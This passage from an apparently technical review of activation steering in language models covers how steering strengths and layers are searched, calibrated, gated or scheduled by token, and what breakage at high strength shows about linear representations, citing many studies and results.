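A search that tries more outputs gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Fan and colleagues tested searches that try many strengths on a single prompt and count a success if the judge accepts any of the answers. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each bad answer, it would have a 60% chance of accepting at least one out of 45. Their judge agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), and its errors at neighbouring strengths are unlikely to be independent, so the success rate is probably inflated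 by less than this example suggests.

### Cost and the choice of layers

The best layer varies between behaviours and models, so a full search has to cover layers as well as coefficients. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 settings per behaviour. With 32 open-ended prompts, that comes to 3,520 answers, each of which needs ratings for behaviour and fluency.

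They shortened this search by ranking the layers by d′, which measures how well the steering direction separates the examples used to build it. Each layer they tried still needed its own sweep of five coefficients. Sweeping only the top layer recovered a median of 83% of the full search's improvement on multiple-choice questions, and sweeping the top three recovered 97%. For open-ended answers, the figures were 89% and 100% with vectors averaged over whole responses, but 33% and 90% with vectors taken from the last token.

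In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched over layers and coefficients together. Their program tried 50 settings per run, using the scores so far to choose the next one. Steering worked well over a broad region of layers and coefficients for some concepts, but only in a narrow region for others. Reaching 95% of the best score found took 13.7 trials on average, or 8.2 when the search was limited to the 15 layers where the example pairs agreed best on a direction. This limit noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

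Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens of an answer whether a strength would succeed, and then generated full answers only for the most promising strengths. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength on every prompt, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The 11% doesn't count the labelled answers needed to train the classifier, so the method makes sense mainly for someone who plans many searches on the same model.

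Many researchers choose the layer first and the coefficient second, which takes less compute than searching over both together but can miss the best combination. *AmbiSteer* compares layers at coefficients of 1 and −1, so a layer that works best at 3 may look weak. Raj chose each layer by its effect on behaviour and considered accuracy only afterwards, so he would have rejected a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage to accuracy.

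Steering several layers or vectors at once makes a grid search impractical. Four coefficients with nine possible values each give 6,561 combinations. *Steer2Adapt* (2026), which combines several steering vectors, instead uses a statistical model of the scores to guide 400 evaluations per run. For edits spread across many layers, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reduces the number of choices by describing the strengths as a peak that tapers off on both sides. Nine numbers then cover the direction and all the layers, and the search over them takes 200 trials. More adjustable values do not always improve results, as the Eiffel Tower experiments showed, and they give a search more ways to fit the noise in its tuning prompts.

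### Which unit to search in

Searching over raw coefficients works for one vector at one layer, but the result rarely carries over to others. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), the best coefficient for difference-of-means vectors was 1. For three other kinds of vector, it was 20 in most models but 2 in Gemma 7B. Fan and colleagues found that probe vectors in Qwen and Gemma needed coefficients about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did. In Llama, probe vectors needed coefficients less than a twentieth as large as in those two models. Xenos and colleagues give this variation as their reason for searching over fractions of the activation norm.

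| Unit of the search | Data required | What transfers | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of a feature's maximum activation | An SAE and a large body of text | A starting range for other features of the same SAE, but not a safe factor for another model | The maximum depends on one extreme token, and a factor that works in one model produces gibberish in another |
| Mean gaps or standard deviations of projections | Examples with and without the behaviour | The meaning of the unit, at any layer or model, if the examples stay the same | Unsuitable examples give a misleading scale, and standard deviations of whole responses are too small for single tokens |
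| Fractions of the activation norm | Ordinary text | A similar starting range across layers and models | Concepts that take up different shares of the activation need different fractions, and outlier tokens distort the norm |
| Raw coefficients | None | Almost nothing, unless vector lengths and activation norms match | The range misses the usable strengths altogether |

Most careful searches therefore combine calibration with a sweep. Calibration sets the unit, so a short grid is likely to contain the usable range, and the sweep then finds the coefficient within it. Xenos and colleagues, for example, could use one grid for every concept in all three of their models. Bas and Novak found that the sweep also needs repeating when the vector changes, even if the only change is a larger set of examples.

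No published study appears to compare these four units on the same steering vectors. The closest is *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, which compares ways of editing an activation rather than ways of finding a coefficient. It uses one direction for several kinds of edit and adjusts their fixed strengths until all of them reach the same average concept score.

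Comparing sweeps in different units would show very little for a single vector added at one layer, because the units only relabel the same edits, and a wide and fine enough sweep would find the same best edit in any units. A useful test would be to choose a coefficient on one group of concepts, layers or models, apply the same number to another group, and measure how much worse it does than a coefficient from a fresh sweep on that group.

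## Changing strength by prompt and token

A sweep finds the coefficient that works best on average, but this can be far from the best value for a particular prompt. A model steered towards joy may need strong steering to answer a tax question cheerfully and hardly any to write a cheerful birthday card. The theory also predicts this variation, since the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

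Edits also accumulate as the model writes. Later layers attend to the edited activations of earlier tokens, and the text already written is about the concept, so the next token tends to start further along the steering direction even before it is edited. In the earlier invented example, ordinary text has a projection of 1, the highest observed value is 9, and each edit adds 6. If 30% of each token's excess over 1 carries over to the next, the projections run 7, 8.8 and 9.3, and settle near 1 + 6/(1 − 0.3) = 9.6. The third token therefore exceeds the highest observed value, although every edit is the same size. Real carry-over won't be a fixed share, but this build-up would help explain why constant steering produced so many repetition loops in the 20-turn conversations that Xenos and colleagues tested.

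Target projection and In-Distribution Steering already make smaller edits to tokens whose activations are far along the steering direction. Other methods adjust the strength using a classifier, the model's own next-token probabilities, or a count of tokens.

### Gating by the current activation

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the edit. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues compute one for every token at every steered layer:

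h ← (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h; λ)

Here T is any steering edit at a global strength λ. For an added vector, the formula reduces to h + g(h)λv. The gate is a logistic classifier, g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b))), which estimates how much the activation resembles those from text that needs steering.

To reduce toxicity, they trained each layer's classifier on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which tokens made it toxic, but during generation the classifier scores individual tokens. They kept only five principal components to limit overfitting.

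The table shows toxicity scores, in percent, for a difference-of-means vector with and without the gate:

| Model | No steering | Constant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

This comparison is fair to the constant baseline. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues swept λ from 0 to 10 for both versions, then chose the value with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. They chose λ using the same test results they reported, which probably makes both versions look better than they are. Adding the gate to two other kinds of edit also lowered toxicity in all three models.

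However, a gate doesn't always beat a well-chosen constant. In Gemma, the constant vector scored 4.5, better than three earlier conditional methods, which scored between 4.6 and 14.1 under the same limits.

The benefit is clearest on prompts that need no steering. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. With constant steering at λ = 1, the model switched to writing about computer code, but with the gate it continued the story even at λ = 2.

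If the classifier can't separate the two groups, its output stays near 0.5 and the method becomes constant steering at about half strength. A logistic classifier can also fail more seriously on text unlike either training group, by giving a wrong output close to 0 or 1.

### Weakening the edit on aligned or unfamiliar prompts

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (COBRAS) adds a separate check for unfamiliar prompts. The method treats a layer's activations as points on a sphere and moves each one along an arc, towards desired examples and away from undesired ones, without changing its length. The total length of the arc, as an angle, is

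T · s · g · θ

where T is a global strength and θ is the angle between the activation and the difference of means. The other two factors weaken the edit:

- The alignment coefficient, s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos θ)), shrinks as the activation comes to point in the desired direction. At the default κ = 20, s is 0.98 when cos θ is −0.1, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.02 when it is 0.1, so it works almost like a switch.
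- The support gate, g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p)), shrinks on unfamiliar prompts. Here r is the share of reference prompts that lie closer to the training examples than this prompt does. With p = 0.7, a prompt at r = 0.85 gets half strength, and one further out than every reference prompt gets none.

The method computes s for every token, but it computes the gate g only once, at the end of the prompt. The gate therefore stays the same even if the answer later moves into unfamiliar material.

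The researchers fitted the steering on TruthfulQA and then tested it on unrelated maths and knowledge questions. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. The "neighbour gate" is a simpler version that uses the distance to undesired training examples and works with any steering method.

| Method | True and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
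| Constant difference of means | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Difference of means with neighbour gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without support gate | 67.6 | 0.6 | 44.4 |
| COBRAS with support gate, p = 0.7 | 63.6 | 49.5 | 61.6 |

Both gates restored the lost maths ability but lowered truthfulness by a few points. However, the researchers searched less thoroughly for the best constant strength. They swept T from 0.1 to 1 for COBRAS, but for the constant vector in Llama they tried only 1 and strengths from 4 to 6, then kept the one with the best result on the target task. A constant between 1 and 4, chosen with maths accuracy in mind, might have preserved more of the maths ability.

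The GSM8K and MMLU prompts may also have been easy to distinguish from TruthfulQA prompts because they included worked examples. The gate cut the average strength to 7% on GSM8K and 0% on MMLU, but only to 50% and 30% on two trivia datasets that used the TruthfulQA instruction. Some of the separation therefore comes from the prompt format, as the paper acknowledges.

The evidence for the alignment coefficient is weaker. Replacing it with a constant that gave the same average step lowered the truthfulness score from 63.6% to 50.4%, but that constant was probably too strong. In a separate test without the support gate, a constant s of 0.5 scored 60.5% and the adaptive version 67.1%, half the earlier gap. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the constant scored higher than the adaptive version, 71.2% to 68.4%, although the researchers had chosen T to suit the adaptive version.

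A gate that turns steering off on unfamiliar prompts protects the model's other abilities, but it would be a poor choice for safety steering. A new kind of jailbreak is an unfamiliar prompt, so the gate could turn the steering off when it is needed.

### Using the change in next-token probabilities

Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim introduced in 2024, needs no classifier. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe its rule. At each token, the model runs once without steering and once with a trial edit at the maximum strength, c_max. The method pools the likeliest tokens from both runs, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 in each run, and sets

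c = min(KL(unsteered ‖ trial), c_max)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model has only two possible next tokens, with unsteered probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the trial edit reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 1.76, and the coefficient is set to the same value. If the trial edit changes them only to 0.95 and 0.05, the coefficient is 0.02. An edit that would make little difference, perhaps because the text already shows the behaviour, is therefore applied very weakly.

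The formula has two weaknesses. A divergence has no natural connection to the length of a steering vector, so using it directly as a coefficient makes the size of the edit depend on how the vector was scaled. The divergence also measures any change, good or bad. If the trial edit breaks the text, the probabilities change enormously and the rule chooses a high strength, limited only by the cap.

Zhu and Zhu compared this rule with several others on OLMo 3 7B. It did not consistently beat a short burst of steering on both the target behaviour and general ability, but they kept the original cap of 2 instead of tuning it for their model. The rule also needs extra runs of the model for every token.

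Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, use the unsteered probabilities to decide when to reject steering. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the attention keys of the user's instructions by 100 instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. Keys are the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives, so scaling them makes the model concentrate on the instructions or, where a key matches poorly, ignore them.

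At each token, DIRECTER first steers all the layers. It accepts the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gives that token at least β = 0.5 times the probability of its own top token. Otherwise, it drops the less influential half of the steered layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered model's top token.

Kang and Kim reduce the number of steered layers because the scaling factor is a poor control. As the factor grew, the change in the model's activations levelled off almost immediately, and accuracy stayed stable for factors from 10 to 100,000. The change grew smoothly as they steered more layers. The levelling off probably comes from the attention softmax, which can't give a token a weight above 1. The effect of additive steering also levels off at large coefficients, but for a different reason, so this result doesn't show where that happens.

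Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 77.5% to 81.8%. Kang and Kim compared this with fixed steering of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. Steering one or two layers raised accuracy slightly, but steering many reduced it steeply. This is a reasonable search for the best fixed setting, since the scaling factor hardly matters. Their comparison with two other attention methods is less fair, because they tuned those methods on IFEval and reused the settings on the other tests.

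They also tried replacing the veto with a limit on KL divergence. On a subset of IFEval, the best limit gave 74.3%, compared with 78.2% for the probability ratio and 72.6% without steering. They suggest that divergence over the whole vocabulary adds up many small changes among unlikely tokens. Dynamic Activation Composition partly avoids this by comparing only the most likely tokens.

A drawback of the veto is that steering can't start a behaviour that the unsteered model is unlikely to produce. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1 and the most likely word has 0.8, the veto blocks the refusal word however strong the steering is.

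### Schedules over tokens

A schedule ignores the activation and sets the strength by position alone. With t = 0 at the last token of the prompt and c₀ as the starting strength, the main schedules are:

- Prefix Steering: c = c₀ for the first k positions, then 0
- Linear decay: c = c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)
- Exponential decay: c = c₀ · exp(−t/τ)
- Power decay: c = c₀ / (1 + ωt)^k, where k is now an exponent

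The table gives the strength remaining at each position as a share of c₀. The values of τ, ω and the exponent come from published experiments, and K = 128 is an example.

| Schedule | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 50 | t = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 5 positions | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, K = 128 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 61% | 0 |
| Exponential, τ = 128 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 68% | 37% |
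| Power, ω = 0.5, exponent 3 | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0.0004% |

"Decay" can therefore mean almost constant steering for a short answer or an edit that is nearly gone after five tokens.

Zhu and Zhu proposed Prefix Steering in October 2026 and tested it on four Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively or politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in one of two formats. Steering only one or five positions often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less loss of general ability. Steering five positions gave more control than steering one, but generally preserved less ability. In some settings, steering throughout had the strongest effect.

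An edit to the last prompt token could even change the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. In the invented example above, a single edit of 6 would shrink to 1.8 and then 0.5, so something else must sustain an effect that lasts this long. It may be the text itself, since a refusal is the natural continuation once a model has written "Sorry". It may also be a lasting change in the model's internal state, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

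Zhu and Zhu tuned constant steering and Prefix Steering with the same search, but it may have suited constant steering less well. They tested strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation norm, and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered ability score. When Xenos and colleagues steered at a single layer, the median best strength was 0.6 or 0.7 of the norm, so 0.1 may have been too weak for constant steering and 1 too strong. A strength of 1 or more is probably less of a problem when only one token is edited. A finer grid would show how much of Prefix Steering's advantage remains.

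They also derived how strong a single edit must be to replace many weaker ones. For one attention head, the matching strength is the strength used at each position, multiplied by the total attention on all the steered positions and divided by the attention on the position of the single edit. If 128 positions receive equal attention, a strength of 0.1 at each corresponds to 12.8 at one. In OLMo, the strength given by this formula produced the closest match of those tested, but a match in attention does not show which strength works best for behaviour.

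The power schedule comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), which steers Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning with one SAE feature. At a constant coefficient of 600, the 2B model wrote "Since Since Since", while a constant coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy. With a decaying coefficient, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.8% to 18.9% in the 2B model and from 22.4% to 52.2% in the 9B model. An output counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

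Xie's results don't establish how much the decay contributed. The main results don't compare it with constant steering, and Xie highlights a decay exponent of 3 for GSM8K but 4 for another maths test. A simpler baseline, starting the answer with a given word, did nearly as well. The 2B model scored 18.4% with "Since", and the 9B model scored 51.6% with "to". The decaying edit may therefore do little more than make the model open with a good word.

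A short schedule is a poor fit for a behaviour that has to recur throughout a long text, because steering does not resume if the model drifts. Zhu and Zhu leave longer outputs and tasks that need control at several stages to future work.

### What someone still has to choose

Each method replaces a single constant with a rule that has settings of its own:

| Method | Still to choose | Values used |
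|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Global strength, control texts, minimum classifier accuracy for steering a layer | Strength 0 to 10; minimum accuracy 0 for toxicity, 75% for bananas |
| COBRAS | Global strength T, sharpness κ, gate threshold p | T = 0.4 or 0.65, κ = 20, p = 0.7 to 0.9 in the tests on unrelated tasks |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | Cap on the coefficient | 2 |
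| DIRECTER | Key scaling factor, veto threshold β | 100 and 0.5 |
| Prefix Steering | Strength, number of positions | 0.01 to 10 norms; 1 or 5 positions |
| Decay schedules | Starting strength, decay time or rate | τ = 128, or ω = 0.5 with exponent 3 or 4 |

Some of these settings work across a range of values. Kang and Kim found that DIRECTER improved IFEval accuracy in four further models at veto thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Other settings can be as sensitive as a steering coefficient. The neighbour gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* halves the edit at a distance set by a percentile of the training data. Moving that percentile from 98 to 99.5 in Llama raised the truthfulness score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral 7B, the same change left GSM8K accuracy at about 36%. A gate threshold therefore needs a separate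 sweep on each model, and the tuning prompts have to include tasks that the steering should not affect.

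## What overshooting shows about linearity

However researchers choose the strength, a large enough edit ruins the text. It is tempting to treat this as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Whether it is depends on which version of the hypothesis is at stake, because "linear" can refer to at least five different claims:

| Claim | What would count against it | Does breakage at high strength count? |
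|---|---|---|
| A concept has a direction | No single direction changes the concept across different texts | No. A real direction can still be pushed too far |
| Distance along the direction encodes intensity | A point between weak and strong examples does not express the concept at a level in between | Only if the break comes at distances that ordinary text reaches |
| Behaviour changes in proportion to distance | Equal steps change behaviour by unequal amounts | Yes, but smaller steps already show this |
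| Steering along the direction leaves other concepts alone | Unrelated behaviours change even when the edit is small | Hardly, because a large enough edit drowns out everything else in the activation |
| All of this holds beyond the natural range | Something that holds inside the range fails outside it | Yes |

Anyone who clamps a feature at ten times its maximum activation and infers its meaning from the output is relying on the last claim, though few people would defend it outright.

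### The argument from breakage and the reply

The argument against linearity starts from the assumption that a model stores weddings as a direction and the intensity of the wedding theme as distance along it. Pushing twice as far should produce text that is more about weddings. Instead, the text turns into fragments, and the concept can vanish altogether, as it did when the Eiffel Tower feature made Llama repeat the letter E. Distance therefore doesn't encode intensity, and the model probably doesn't use the direction as the hypothesis describes.

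This argument assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly too. It doesn't, and normalisation and the softmax are enough to break the text by themselves. As an invented example, suppose that a model stores every concept linearly and that the original activation gives the correct next token a lead of 10 over each of 1,000 ungrammatical ones. The steering vector is perpendicular to that activation and adds the same amount to all 1,001 scores, so it carries no information about grammar. Normalisation still shrinks the original activation's contribution as the edit grows:

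| Relative strength | Lead of the correct token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 88% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 54% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8% |

The concepts are equally linear in every row. The simplified predictor that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed has no normalisation and is linear all the way to the softmax, yet its output still collapses onto a few tokens at high strength.

The reply doesn't establish that real concepts are linear. It shows that breakage would occur either way, so breakage can't settle the question.

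### Edits that activate silent units

The nonlinear layers after the edit can also behave in ways they never do on ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a circuit small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs and three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The circuit adds the three outputs and predicts "class A" if the total is positive.

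| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference of means makes the circuit classify both class B examples as class A. It does so for the first example through unit 3, which no natural example activates, and for the second through unit 1, which real class A examples also use. Someone who saw only the output would count both as successes and might conclude that the vector had reproduced the circuit's normal way of recognising class A.

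The edit in this circuit is exactly one mean gap long, so an edit can trigger abnormal computation without overshooting. Longer edits presumably make abnormal computation more likely.

Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if the steered activation is moved to the nearest point between the two class A examples, which they take to confirm that the abnormal activation caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest point is the average of the two examples, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the circuit gives that average a total of zero. Since the circuit doesn't classify even the mean of class A as class A, the effect would have disappeared whatever had caused it.

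An edit can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context input to the circuit. With their weights, that input has to exceed 1.25 to switch a natural example to the third class, but only 0.75 to switch the first steered example. Something similar could explain why the models steered by Goyal and Daumé stayed mostly safe on ordinary prompts but became much less safe under jailbreaks, although nobody has tested this.

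Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention in real models: difference-of-means edits, SAE reconstructions and swaps of a learned subspace. They found that all three produced activations measurably different from natural ones, but they stress that such a difference can be harmless, for instance when it lies in directions that later layers ignore. Whether the difference matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

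### Comparison with random directions

The random vectors used as controls in a sweep can also help explain why steering breaks the text. If a random vector as long as the steering vector also ruins the text, we learn little about the concept from the breakage. If the text stays intact, the breakage depends on the steering vector's direction.

Random vectors eventually break text as their strength increases. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) tested them on Gemma 2 2B, where coherence stayed flat at small displacements and then fell gradually. Random vectors can also change the behaviour under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model at six strengths, and a single random direction lowered the share of outputs scored as "social" by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Compared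 with that random direction, the learned one raised the share by 24 and 34 points. Without this control, the estimate of the concept's effect would have included some general disruption and could have been too high or too low.

A concept may still be linear even if its vector makes the text incoherent at a much lower strength than a random vector does, because only the concept vector would be expected to narrow the output to a few of the concept's own words. Stronger evidence against linearity would be a concept that fades or turns into something else while the text stays fluent and random vectors of the same length have little effect.

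Random vectors are also nearly perpendicular to the concept vector, so they almost never test directions close to it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared random vectors with vectors built from the same examples as the concept vector but with randomly flipped signs, across 960 interventions on Qwen3 14B. About a quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept vector. Their effects had a 0.94 correlation with that similarity, so a sign-flipped vector that works may do so because it still points partly in the concept vector's direction.

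*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* proposes a further check. If a vector for Paris makes Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo should do the reverse. General disruption could favor one city by accident, but it is unlikely to favor whichever city the vector represents.

### Plateaus in the residual stream

Tests at smaller displacements are more informative about linearity, and several give evidence against a proportional response. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation just after the first layer and moved it in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They measured how far the model's final activation moved as they did this.

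For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed near either end and jumped somewhere in the middle. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the jump became steeper in larger models and with more training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. The models were from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Results were similar in several other families but not in Gemma.

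In a model with such plateaus, a small edit can have almost no effect while a slightly larger one changes the output sharply. The effect is therefore not proportional to the size of the edit, even over distances no longer than the gap between two ordinary activations. Each concept could still have its own direction, because later layers could apply a threshold to the activation's component along that direction.

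Equal steps in opposite directions can also have unequal effects. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), an earlier study by Lindsey found that removing an SAE feature affected performance significantly more than doubling it, although both edits change the feature by the same amount.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests why plateaus might exist. Researchers commonly assume that models store more features than they have dimensions. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature spills slightly into the directions of others. To compute reliably, a model would have to suppress this spillover while still responding to real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a feature's own direction than to a mixture of two features.

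To test this, they rotated activations at an early layer, without changing their length, until the response near the output crossed a threshold. They did this for pairs of single directions and for mixtures of each pair, then fitted an exponent p. At p = 2, a mixture reaches the threshold as easily as either direction alone. Above 2, it needs a larger push. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push must be larger by a factor of

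2^(1/2 − 1/p)

| Type of direction | Average p in Gemma 2 9B | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Found by searching for sensitive directions | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | under 1% |

The difference-of-means result held in five other models. The measured effect is small, but the true effect may be larger because candidate directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from those features.

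This is evidence that models treat some directions as special, which supports the most basic linear claim. But the experiment depends on plateaus, which count against proportional behaviour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. They also found in preliminary work that a high p doesn't guarantee that a direction is a feature.

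### Curved features

If a model arranges a concept along a curve, a straight edit can fail even between two ordinary values. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 22% as far from the centre as an actual day. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is at 90% of the normal distance, so a test that used only neighbouring days could miss the curve.

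*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found evidence against the claim that distance along one direction encodes a value. It examined activations that lead a model to predict numbers from a normal distribution, and tried to shift the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 moved the mean, but by the time it reached 500, the predictions were spread too widely. Following the curve through the intermediate activations kept the spread close to its usual level. Overshooting doesn't explain the difference, because a mean of 500 is well within the range the model ordinarily represents.

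*Curveball Steering* (2026) goes further and concludes that activations often violate the linear assumption, to a degree that depends on the concept. It bends the steering path to follow the activations. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, it reports more reliable results than steering in a straight line, especially where the curvature is high. Better steering is only indirect evidence of curvature, because a curved method might do better just by having more freedom to fit the data.

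Straight edits can also disturb other concepts because of the softmax rather than because of how the model stores those concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compares ordinary addition with a "dual" method designed around the softmax. Partway through an edit meant to move probability from one word to its counterpart, ordinary addition shifted more of that probability to neutral words and changed unrelated predictions more than the dual method did. Some side effects may therefore come from how researchers apply the edit, and a better method could avoid them without changing the concept's direction.

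### Inputs that respond in reverse

Testing inputs one at a time is the hardest test of the claim that one direction works for a concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of two-option questions. They multiplied a difference-of-means vector by factors from −1.5 to 1.5 and added it at the last token. For each question, they fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores as the factor changed. A negative slope means steering pushed the model away from the intended answer.

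Every dataset had a wide spread of slopes, and in several nearly half the questions moved the wrong way. These edits were never longer than 1.5 mean gaps, so overshooting is an unlikely explanation.

The answer format was part of the cause. The researchers had balanced the examples so that the intended answer was equally often A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where that applied. Steering still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured letter changed from dataset to dataset. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

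A reversed response is stronger evidence against a particular vector than against linear representation, because the vector may mix the behaviour with answer format or combine several behaviours that a dataset labels as one. Tan and colleagues also mention that some behaviours may have no linear representation.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* followed up on this with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. The thesis concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour, though noisy examples or several separate linear features could also explain the data. The thesis also found that vectors built from different prompt formats pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works need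 not be *the* direction for the behaviour.

Increasing the strength doesn't resolve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the scores in the intended direction, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. We would expect this if the steering vector had begun to determine the output regardless of the prompt. Agreement between prompts at that strength isn't evidence for or against their sharing a representation of the behaviour.

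### Predicting side effects with a linear map

Chalnev and colleagues tested a different kind of linearity: whether a linear formula can predict what a steering vector will do to the text. They took 50,000 directions from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and steered with each of them. They then passed the resulting text back through the unsteered model and used a second SAE, with 16,384 features, to record how much each feature's average activity had changed. Finally, they fitted

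ŷ = xM + b

where x is a steering vector of length 1, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, M is a matrix and b is a constant shift shared by all the vectors.

The measurements showed that a direction can produce something other than what it detects. One feature responded to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which tend to come next. Another feature responded to "say" but increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

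To build a steering vector for a chosen feature, they took the matching column of M and subtracted a vector based on the shared shift b. They scored the text with the same product of target and coherence ratings as Soo and colleagues, and took the best displacement for each method. The averages cover nine topics:

| Model | Targeted vector | Difference of means | SAE direction |
|---|---|---|---|
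| Gemma 2 2B | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The linear map evidently contains useful information about side effects and generalises well enough to produce better vectors. This is some evidence that steering effects combine predictably.

However, the map doesn't show that effects grow in proportion to strength. Chalnev and colleagues tested each vector at a single strength, chosen to raise cross-entropy by 0.5, so the map describes how effects vary with direction at a fixed level of damage. They also don't report how accurately it predicts the effects of new vectors.

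If the map were exact, inverting it would give the best vector, the one that raises the target feature while changing the others as little as possible. Vectors made this way averaged only 0.12, which suggests the map has limits. It may be too inaccurate to invert usefully, since inversion magnifies small errors, or the true effects may not be linear enough.

The shared shift b could represent the disruption common to most edits of this size. Steering with only the correction for b raised coherence from 0.64 without steering to a peak of 0.72, while random vectors never raised coherence. Chalnev and colleagues warn that the judge may have given higher scores only because the text contained more proper nouns.

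### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

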